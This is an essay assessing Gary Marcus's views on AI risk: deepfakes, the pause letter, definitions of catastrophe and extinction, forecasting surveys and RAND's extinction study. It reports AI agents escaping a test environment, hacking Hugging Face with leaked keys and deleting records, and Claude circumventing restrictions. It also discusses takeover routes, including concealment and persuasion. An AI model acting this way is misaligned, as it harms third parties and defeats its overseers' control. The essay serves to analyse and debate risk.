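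The elections of 2024 did not go as Marcus predicted. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan, the Princeton critics of the pause letter, reviewed 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections worldwide. Half were not meant to deceive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US election. It attributed the lack of evidence mainly to a shortage of data on how such material affects voters, and thought deceptive AI content had still inflamed the debate.

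Later research partly supports Marcus, though for a different mechanism. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had people in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to a chatbot that argued for a candidate. The conversations shifted preferences by more than television-style political advertisements usually do. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and a campaign would have to find willing listeners. Marcus was right that AI would make persuasive falsehoods cheap to produce, but he underestimated how much else a propagandist needs.

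### The agents of 2026

His warnings about access and control have held up much better. In August 2026, Brangham and Norris reported in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a supposedly sealed test environment. The agents got onto the internet and, without anyone telling them to, worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Some tried to delete the records of what they had done.

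In an interview with Brangham, Marcus read out a message one system had produced during the attack. It described using leaked tokens, which are digital keys, and included the sentence "This is arguably unauthorized." A simple monitoring program could have looked for sentences like that, and Marcus was astonished that OpenAI had missed it. He agreed that the systems were getting more powerful but thought the weak oversight deserved as much attention. He wanted industry standards that change with the technology, and criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm.

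Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These incidents confirm that companies were giving poorly controlled systems too much access, but they also raise one problem for Marcus's argument. He told Brangham that the agents were "fundamentally not actually that smart" and could not really understand an instruction not to steal credentials. That may be true, but they found the leaked keys and used them. The agents gained access through skill, without anyone giving them the equivalent of the nuclear codes, and Marcus's contrast between power and intelligence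 leaves out that possibility.

The damage so far has been modest compared with Marcus's scenarios. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, found that security testers and well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important hacks that autumn, so there had been no major damage. He did not expect this luck to last. Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, quotes an interview with David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI. Robinson said a loss of control could do much more harm than a nuclear power station meltdown, and that the industry's safety controls were nowhere near what people expect of such a plant. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*.

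### A training pause for systems already in use

Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that a halt on training would not address harms from models already in use. A criminal who was using GPT-4 in March 2023, for example, could have kept using it throughout the proposed six-month pause. Fast Company Middle East's *Is the letter calling for a pause on AI an impossible ask?* made the same point at the time, saying that the genie was already out of the bottle.

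Marcus never answered this objection directly, but he came close to stating it himself in his follow-up post, where he defended the letter for leaving GPT-4 alone while calling for curbs on systems already in use.

Marcus came closest to answering this in the interview with Calcalist, whose reporter told him the letter sounded much harsher than he did. He said he would have written it differently and that it dwelt too much on long-term dangers. But he thought it had achieved its purpose of raising awareness, since Congress had stopped ignoring the problem and senators had started calling him once or twice a week. He also repeated his February proposal to hold back mass deployment. He seems to have seen the letter as a way to get that proposal considered, even though the letter did not include it.

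A better defence of the pause is that regulators who spend a year writing rules for GPT-4 may find that companies have moved on to stronger models by the time they finish. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* supported a brief pause on similar grounds, arguing that AI could soon change faster than society can process. Marcus's March essay is consistent with this argument, since he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for future systems that might be even harder to control. Delaying the next model would have stopped the problem from growing while governments caught up, though it would not have made GPT-4 any safer.

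Buying time only works if governments use it. By September 2026, Marcus had lost faith in Washington. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) complained that Congress had not voted on anything substantial since his testimony more than three years earlier. Six months probably wouldn't have been enough either. A halt might have put more pressure on Congress than a warning did. Still, buying time was a decent reason to sign the letter, but not much of an answer to the mismatch.

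His demands in 2026 match his argument more closely. In the boycott essay he called for a pause on building, "or at least deploying", AI that people cannot trust, and for an end to its internet access. A month later he wanted the government to recall open-ended agents from the market, as it would a car with defective brakes. Yet a recall alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing them. Since a company can lose control of a system before selling it, the pause letter's focus on what happens inside laboratories looks wiser than it did in 2023, when Marcus was mainly worried about products.

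### When AI is no longer mediocre

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, verified the result. The word "mediocre" no longer describes systems like this well.

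Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing". He stressed that Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and argued that AGI would not have needed a guide. The need for a guide offers little reassurance about risk, because the criminals in Marcus's scenarios would guide the AI themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, was more worried by the result. Mowshowitz quotes him as expecting the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test, including improving AI.

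Whether Marcus's argument still holds as AI improves depends on why he thinks AI is dangerous. If the danger comes from mistakes, better AI should reduce it. A chatbot that no longer invents accusations against law professors does less harm, and the sensible policy might even be to develop AI faster. Marcus sometimes wrote as if this were his view. In his essay on p(doom), he was more worried about mediocre AI than about AI "so smart it could catch its own errors".

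If the danger comes from poor control, better AI can make it worse. A more capable agent can find more leaked keys and get around more restrictions, and its overseers have a harder time checking its work. Marcus took this view too, writing in the March essay that "The real issue is control." This version of the argument assumes only that AI systems can do things people can't stop them from doing, not that the systems are weak. The incidents of 2026 showed quite clearly that this assumption holds.

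Marcus has tried to reconcile the two by appealing to reliability. In the boycott essay he insisted that the trouble was that machines were unreliable and had too much power, not that they were "too smart". The Riemann proof doesn't refute this. Lean could reject every faulty step, so Claude could make many mistakes and still reach a correct proof. Nothing comparable checks an agent's actions on the open internet, so a system that is brilliant at mathematics can still be unsafe with a password.

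Marcus's proposed solution is less convincing. He wants AI to return to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, and he points out that no search engine or route planner has ever escaped its confines and hacked a website. But a route planner is safe largely because it has one narrow job and very little power. Determinism makes a program easier to test, but conventional software can still do harm, as the Morris worm did.

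In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus replied to a journalist who had accused sceptics of offering false comfort. He rejected the idea that a stupid AI can't be dangerous. He also said he would bet heavily that language models were reaching diminishing returns, but that even a 5% chance of his being wrong was reason enough to start preparing immediately for much stronger AI. That bet looks poor now, but his advice to prepare still holds because it didn't depend on his being right about diminishing returns.

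In September 2026, Marcus (2026) still denied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that machines were superintelligent, but he assumed that one day they would be. If so, an argument that depends on AI being weak will eventually stop applying, leaving only the argument about control. That argument applies to superintelligence at least as strongly as to a chatbot, so anyone it persuades to worry about GPT-4 ought to worry more about later systems.

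## How catastrophic, existential and extinction risk differ

Marcus says he is very worried about powerful AI but does not expect it to kill everyone, and he explains this position by separating catastrophe from extinction. Many writers on AI also use a broader category, existential risk, which overlaps with both. The three are easy to confuse, and Marcus has sometimes confused them himself.

### Three definitions

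Extinction is the death of every human being. Existential risk is broader. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), used the term for dangers that might wipe out humanity or "destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life". The second category includes futures where people survive but can never recover what they lost. Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, similarly defined an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential".

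Bostrom and Ord differ over whose future matters. If machines killed everyone and then built a thriving civilisation of their own, that would plainly be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, but it may not be by Bostrom's, since the machines would be intelligent life that originated on Earth. Most writing about AI follows Ord in focusing on what happens to humanity.

There is no agreed threshold for a catastrophe. In the introduction to a book they edited on global catastrophic risks, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković wrote that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would be too little for a global catastrophe, while 10 million deaths or $10 trillion would be enough. They left the range in between open. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 AI experts, used a lower threshold for catastrophic outcomes of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

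Marcus's threshold is higher. In his essay *p(doom)*, he defined a catastrophe as an incident that kills "(say) one percent or more of the population". He didn't say which population, but the rest of the passage is about humanity as a whole. One percent of about 8.2 billion people is 82 million, roughly eight times a death toll that Bostrom and Ćirković considered enough for a catastrophe.

The essay in which Marcus spelled out his definition dates from late August 2023, about three months after the extinction statement appeared. *AI #27*, a weekly news round-up, discussed the essay as new in an issue that also joked about the first Republican presidential debate, held on 23 August.

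He had drawn a rougher version of the distinction in an interview with the news agency AFP in early June. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) quotes him as saying that he was worried about AI systems that nobody controls very well, but that the risks were "maybe not literally existential". By "existential" he evidently meant extinction. In the same interview, which TerraDaily also carried, he feared that people who won elections through disinformation might "change the rules" and make democracy very hard to sustain. If that happened everywhere and nobody could ever reverse it, it would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, even if it killed no one.

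### p(doom) and p(catastrophe)

People in AI use p(doom) for their personal estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. Marcus takes "doom" literally, as everyone dying, perhaps within the next hundred years. But according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the word generally also covers the collapse of civilisation and the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

This makes published figures hard to compare. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the exact wording, and they don't separate extinction from disempowerment. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the estimates of Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at about 10 to 25%, but it takes them from interviews in which the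 three were not answering the same question. In Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025), the two men argued over whether p(doom) is about 50% or less than 1%. Such numbers can't be properly compared without knowing whether both people mean extinction.

Marcus's companion term, p(catastrophe), is the probability of an incident that passes his one percent threshold. The two are related by a simple rule. Killing everyone also kills more than one percent of the population, so extinction is a special case of catastrophe, and

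P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction | catastrophe).

The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the chance that a catastrophe, if it happens, kills everybody. If, for illustration, the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10%, and 2% of such catastrophes would end in extinction, then the chance of extinction is 10% × 2% = 0.2%, or one in 500. The rule assumes that people die in an incident. A species that dwindled away over centuries because it had too few children would go extinct without a catastrophe as Marcus defines it.

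So extinction can never be more likely than catastrophe. Marcus made the stronger claim that catastrophe is much more likely, which is true only if most catastrophes leave survivors. Yudkowsky would deny that they do. He thinks a superintelligence would by default kill everyone, which puts the last term in the formula close to 100% for the disasters he has in mind. He and Marcus could agree about how likely AI is to cause a disaster and still disagree greatly about how likely extinction is.

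The formula also gives people who fear extinction a reason to help prevent smaller disasters. If a policy halves the chance of catastrophe and leaves the last term unchanged, it halves the chance of extinction too. But a policy could easily prevent the milder catastrophes and do nothing about the worst. For example, better defences for power grids would probably stop some criminals but not a superintelligence.

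Existential risk needs a longer formula, because humanity could lose its future without any mass death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the probability of catastrophe separately for this reason, and gives the example of people permanently losing meaningful control through gradual changes in their institutions. The total is

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential | catastrophe) + P(no catastrophe) × P(existential | no catastrophe).

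If the chance of catastrophe is again an illustrative 10%, and one catastrophe in ten ruins humanity's prospects for good, the existential risk from catastrophes is 1%. If 5% of the futures without a catastrophe end in a permanent loss of control, that adds 90% × 5% = 4.5%, for a total of 5.5%. With these numbers, someone who counted only deaths would overlook about four-fifths of the existential risk.

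Marcus used two conditional probabilities of his own: p(doom | superintelligence), the chance of extinction if superintelligence exists, and p(catastrophe | widespread AI adoption), the chance of catastrophe if AI is widely adopted. He thought people should worry about the risk from adoption even if they considered superintelligence science fiction.

The two figures can't show which danger is greater, though, because their conditions aren't equally likely. AI adoption is already widespread, while nobody knows whether or when superintelligence will arrive. Suppose, again for illustration, that superintelligence has a 25% chance of arriving this century and would then bring a 20% chance of extinction. The overall chance of extinction by that route is 5%. If widespread adoption brings a 5% chance of catastrophe, the overall chance is also about 5%, because adoption is already widespread.

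The smallest event Marcus counts as a catastrophe would kill 82 million people, while doom would kill a hundred times as many. The two probabilities also overlap. A world with superintelligence would presumably have adopted AI widely, so p(catastrophe | widespread AI adoption) includes some futures in which a superintelligence kills everyone.

### Five test cases

| Case | Catastrophe (Marcus) | Existential catastrophe (Ord) | Extinction |
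|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | No | No | No |
| Second World War | Yes | No | No |
| Large nuclear war | Very probably | Only if civilisation never recovers | Only if nobody survives anywhere |
| Permanent worldwide dictatorship | Only if it also kills on that scale | Yes | No |
| Slow loss of human control without mass death | No | Depends on what people can still decide | No |

Marcus put Covid's death toll at about one human in a thousand, a tenth of what his definition requires. The World Health Organization had already estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. That is about 0.2% of humanity, still well short of Marcus's threshold, but it exceeds the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković required for a global catastrophe.

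The Second World War killed between 70 and 85 million people out of about 2.3 billion, or more than 3%. It was a catastrophe by Marcus's definition, if a six-year war counts as a single incident, but the world recovered. A large nuclear war could kill far more. Marcus expected one to "set back civilization immensely" but not to kill everybody. It would be existential if the survivors could not rebuild.

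A dictatorship that ruled the whole world for ever could destroy humanity's potential without killing 82 million people, although past dictatorships give little reason to expect so few deaths. It would be existential because it was permanent, so a terrible regime that fell after fifty years would not meet Ord's definition.

A slow loss of control to AI is the hardest case to classify. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish two versions in *AI Survival Stories*. In one, AI systems dominate so thoroughly that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. In the other, the systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. The philosophers call only the first existential. Ord's definition might also cover the second, because a comfortable population that could never take back its government has arguably lost much of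 its potential.

Neither version would meet Marcus's threshold for a catastrophe. But he contradicted that threshold a few paragraphs after setting it, near the end of the same essay, when he wrote that "you can have catastrophe without mass death". He was imagining a world where rich families hire human tutors and poor families rely on cheap AI that gets things wrong. He seems to have wanted "catastrophe" to mean both a death toll he could attach a probability to and a society that has gone badly wrong.

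### Harm that builds up

The definitions classify outcomes, but people often use them to classify causes too, putting rogue superintelligence under existential risk and disinformation, bias or fraud under ordinary social harm. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that classifying causes this way is a mistake.

She calls the usual picture decisive risk, in which a sudden large event, such as a superintelligence taking over, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Ord described an existential catastrophe this way, as "the decisive moment of human history". She proposes an alternative, accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society and make each new one harder to recover from, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which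 no single emission matters much.

Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made reasonable public debate almost impossible, and criminals can attack infrastructure through networks of insecure household devices. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Weakened financial markets collapse and riots follow. Governments can't coordinate a response because nobody trusts anybody, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

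Marcus's scenario of a power cut that leads to war is much like the last part of this story. But he begins with the attack, while Kasirzadeh explains why the attack does so much damage. In her account, the harms Marcus listed under current AI, such as cybercrime and disinformation, make the final disaster possible. Someone who tried to reduce existential risk but ignored those harms would therefore address only part of the problem.

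Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or preventing recovery. She replies that they were far less connected, and that Covid showed how quickly a crisis in one region now spreads to the rest. This shows that a collapse could be worldwide, but not that it would be permanent, and the world did recover from Covid. Her scenario could end as a very large catastrophe with survivors who rebuild.

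Her argument also doesn't refute the definitions, since extinction is the same outcome whether it takes an afternoon or fifty years. It is a stronger objection to Marcus's phrase "an incident". If AI-related disruption killed 0.2% of humanity every year for ten years, about 160 million people would die, twice his threshold, though perhaps no single incident would reach it. Counting deaths over a set period would work better, and forecasters have done so.

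### What forecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked separate questions about AI catastrophe and AI extinction. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants. Roughly half were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics.

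The participants worked through four stages, alone and in teams, and wrote out their reasons, as Rose Hadshar explains in a summary written with the institute. Good explanations could win prizes. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. For this tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 820 million people today. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for AI:

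| Group | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Like Marcus, both the superforecasters and the experts thought catastrophe several times likelier than extinction. His threshold for catastrophe is a tenth of the tournament's, so they would presumably have given a higher figure for his p(catastrophe). Dividing each group's median 2100 forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a chance of extinction, given an AI catastrophe, of about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. These figures are rough, because the ratio of two medians need not match what any individual believed.

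The superforecasters' median estimates for nuclear weapons were 4% for catastrophe and 0.074% for extinction, which is less than 2% of the catastrophe figure. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction.

A survey after the tournament asked for the probability of extinction if AGI arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction in the tournament. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The wording had changed, and the later question wasn't limited to extinction caused by AI, but the superforecasters' low estimates in the tournament evidently came in large part from doubting that AGI would arrive soon.

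Later results have weakened those doubts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked the questions that had answers by 2025. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views on long-range risk, so the experts' better forecast does not show that they were also right about extinction.

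Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's mind. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because nobody would be able to embarrass them over a forecast for 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together people concerned about AI and people sceptical of the danger. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. When the groups considered the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including major falls in population and very low well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. The longer period explains some of this convergence, so the two sets of figures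 aren't directly comparable. But they show that people who dismiss near-term extinction may still see a substantial chance of AI doing enormous harm.

The newest figures come from a survey in May and June 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The survey again defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and AI remains only a capable assistant to human workers. The estimate rose to 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The report gives no figure for extinction.

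The same survey asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050. The median estimate for a catastrophe by then was 5%, even with rapid progress. A headline could fairly give either number as the chance of an AI "disaster".

### Whether the last one percent matters most

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it was a serious mistake to judge a disaster that kills 99% of humanity almost as bad as one that kills everyone, even though the death tolls are close. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. He supposed that most people would see the largest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much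 greater.

He reasoned that most of human history may still lie ahead, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. If one percent of people survived, their descendants could rebuild and have nearly all of that future, but extinction would prevent it.

Rough arithmetic shows how much this could matter. A steady population of eight billion, with lives of 80 years, has 100 million births a year. Over a million years, 100 trillion people would be born, about 12,000 times the number alive now. The earlier illustration used a 10% chance of catastrophe, including a 0.2% chance of extinction. That leaves a 9.8% chance of a catastrophe that stops short of extinction, and at 82 million deaths each, the expected loss is about eight million lives. The expected loss of future lives from extinction is 0.2% of 100 trillion, or 200 billion.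 By this calculation, extinction matters far more than catastrophe, although it is fifty times less likely.

Parfit's comparison depends on the survivors recovering. If the surviving one percent lived in permanent misery, the war that killed the other 99 percent would destroy nearly as much of the future as a war that killed everyone. His argument therefore supports concern about permanent loss, which includes a lasting dictatorship as well as extinction. That makes it a better argument for Ord's category of existential risk than for treating extinction as unique.

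One way to resist it is to give less weight to people who live later. Economists often discount future benefits by a fixed percentage each year. At 1% a year, an endless future counts for about as much as 100 years at full weight, or ten billion lives in this example. That is not much more than the number of people alive today, so Parfit's two steps become about equally large. At 2%, the step from peace to the first war is clearly larger.

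At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today matters as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. The mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey called discounting of this kind "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and Parfit also rejected it. A more defensible reason to discount is that humanity may not last anyway. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used a rate of 0.1% a year for that reason. But at that rate the future still counts for about 100 billion lives, so most of Parfit's conclusion still holds.

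Other philosophers deny that people who never exist lose anything. Extinction would then be terrible for the people it killed and for anyone whose life's work depended on a next generation, but the trillions of people who would never be born would not add to the harm. This view avoids strange trade-offs between people alive now and people in later centuries, but it makes it hard to explain what would be wrong with everyone now alive happily agreeing to be the last generation.

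One can also accept the value of the future but refuse to let tiny probabilities decide what to do. If 100 trillion lives are at stake, even a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them is worth 100,000 lives on average. By this reasoning, someone could justify almost any sacrifice by claiming that enough lives depend on it. Bostrom illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 ignores roughly that chance of dying within the next day.

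Buffon's rule would not clearly justify ignoring the risk of human extinction from AI. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is about one in 260, far above his limit, but spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 it is about one in 20,000 a year, which is below it. The rule is not much of a guide here, because its answer depends on whether the risk is measured over a year or a lifetime. It is a stronger objection to particular policies. If a six-month pause cut a 0.38% risk by a thousandth of its size, the pause's chance of preventing extinction would be about one in 260,000, and its supporters would do better to defend it on other grounds.

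In his essay, Marcus compares the likelihood of catastrophe and extinction but doesn't discuss how much worse extinction would be. To conclude that catastrophe deserves more worry, he needs either one of these replies to Parfit or a probability of extinction low enough to offset the difference in severity.

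## Could AI kill every human being?

Marcus puts the probability of extinction low, and his reasons have changed little since 2023. He gave them in his essay on p(doom), in a two-hour debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira in May 2025, in a book review for the Times Literary Supplement in September 2025, and in a September 2026 post answering Jacob Coxon. Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and had earlier spent more than two years at OpenAI, was telling television viewers that humans might not be here in five years.

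Marcus never set his reasons out as a list, but they come to this:

1. People live all over the world, are genetically diverse and are resourceful.
2. Killing every one of them would be hard even for someone who was trying.
3. Nobody has described a convincing way for AI to do it.
4. Machines show no malice and no will to dominate.
5. Superintelligence is not close.
6. So AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity any time soon.

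The words "any time soon" matter because in 2023 Marcus took p(doom) to cover about a hundred years, and ten years earlier he had thought it likely that machines would surpass people at just about everything before 2100. Even if superintelligence is some way off, it could still arrive within that period, so his doubts about extinction have to rest mostly on his claims about human survival.

### Scattered people and the RAND study

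Marcus used the dispersal argument on Doom Debates against Shapira, who put p(doom) at about 50%, while Marcus put it at less than 1%. Marcus argued that AI might kill some people, but surely not all of them. He feared bad actors more than malicious robots, and he thought that even someone making biological weapons at home could eventually be stopped, though perhaps after doing a lot of damage.

In the same month RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which tested nearly the same idea. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They then tried to disprove this.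 They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they ignored any disaster that left survivors able to revive the species.

| Means | What might save people | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Too few warheads to hit everyone or irradiate all the farmland | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered diseases | Isolated communities cut themselves off | Likelihood unknown, but possible |
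| Carbon dioxide | People move, to the poles if necessary | Not an extinction threat |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Nothing, once enough gas is in the air | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

The nuclear result supports what Marcus wrote in 2023. The researchers considered three ways AI could start a nuclear war. A government could make AI part of its decision-making, AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false data, or it could take over poorly protected systems. But even if AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and some people would probably survive the winter that followed.

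Disease is harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the researchers thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone it reached. If three diseases each killed 99% of the people who caught them, and surviving one didn't improve a person's chances against the others, one person in a million would survive all three, or about 8,200 people. A fourth disease would reduce that to about 82. Genetic diversity would help, since some people may have inherited resistance to more than one of the diseases, but it might not help enough.

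Dispersal helps more, because if one person in 100,000 lives somewhere the diseases never reach, 82,000 people survive however deadly the diseases are. An AI would have to find and kill them. By then most of the people who run its power stations and data centres would be dead, and the researchers thought the infrastructure would almost certainly shut down. Robots could remove that obstacle. In a separate paper, RAND warned that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

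Greenhouse gases are the most serious problem for Marcus's position. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Distance protects people from bombs and infections, but not from a change in the whole atmosphere. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but they couldn't see what AI would contribute to it. Somebody would have to make enormous amounts of the gas unnoticed, and a human conspiracy would face the same difficulty.

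The methods could also be combined. A disease would not have to kill as many people if nuclear missiles then hit the surviving towns. The researchers also pointed out that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so survivors of the attack might still die out later. This makes Vermeer's figure of a few thousand less reassuring.

He and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

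- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the necessary physical systems;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

An AI that lacked even one of these four would fail. Vermeer acknowledged that someone might build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Primitive versions of two already exist. In 2023, GPT-4, with some human help, persuaded a worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it, and some of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 tried to delete the records. No existing system is close to being able to run a power grid and a chip industry without human engineers.

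The Existential Risk Observatory objected to the study's whole approach in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that conquerors seldom kill everybody. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one death for every 8,000 people in the country. That figure excludes soldiers who had already died in the invasion. An AI could likewise win by showing enough strength, or by manipulating people until they didn't resist. Once in control, it could take as long as it liked to kill the remaining people.

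This is a good objection to RAND, because a gas factory doesn't need to be hidden if nobody is left who could close it. It is also a reply to Marcus, who complained in his answer to Coxon that Doomers seem to know "not the slightest thing about how war works", although they are in effect imagining a war between people and machines. Wars usually end when one side gives up, so a machine would not need to fight its way into every valley to win.

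Marcus could argue that surrender isn't extinction, and that most of the Dutch were still alive in 1945. But the occupiers had used their control to murder about three quarters of the country's Jews. Control makes killing on that scale much easier, but it doesn't explain why a machine would want to kill people it had already beaten, and the observatory offers no motive. A reader also complained that the reply gave no concrete example of how AI would kill everyone.

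### A stronger player's moves

Marcus had already answered his own complaint about missing scenarios in his 2023 essay. He wrote that he couldn't think of a compelling way for machines to kill everyone, but warned readers not to make much of this because "poverty-of-the-imagination arguments" have a poor record. Some people could not imagine heavier-than-air flight or nuclear weapons, and in the Reagan era he himself had not imagined that a game show host could become president. He could also faintly imagine one route to extinction, in which criminals use AI to invent new toxins and the plan goes wrong.

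Yudkowsky and Nate Soares turn this concession into an argument in their 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that he announced its new strategy, "death with dignity", on April Fool's Day 2022. A LessWrong forum post, *Book Review*, adds conditions that the book's title omits. It explains that the prediction covers only a superintelligence developed with methods similar to today's, in a world similar to today's. The reviewer agreed with that prediction but wanted to add "probably".

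Yudkowsky and Soares say that a weaker player cannot foresee a stronger one's moves. An ordinary chess player facing the best program can be certain of losing without knowing how. If the player could predict the program's moves, they would be as good as the program. So when Marcus demands to know exactly how a superintelligence would kill everyone, he is asking for something nobody could supply even if the danger were real. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explains that the two do tell a story of how it might happen, but present it as one possible illustration, not a prediction.

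The comparison with chess is only partly convincing. The program starts with pieces as good as its opponent's. If it started with only a king, it could never beat a beginner, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Intelligence isn't enough to win from every position, and how good AI's position is depends on physical facts, such as what pathogens can do and who controls the factories. RAND's researchers studied those facts, but they examined only three kinds of weapon, all of them familiar. A superintelligence might find a fourth, which a chess program can't do because the pieces are fixed.

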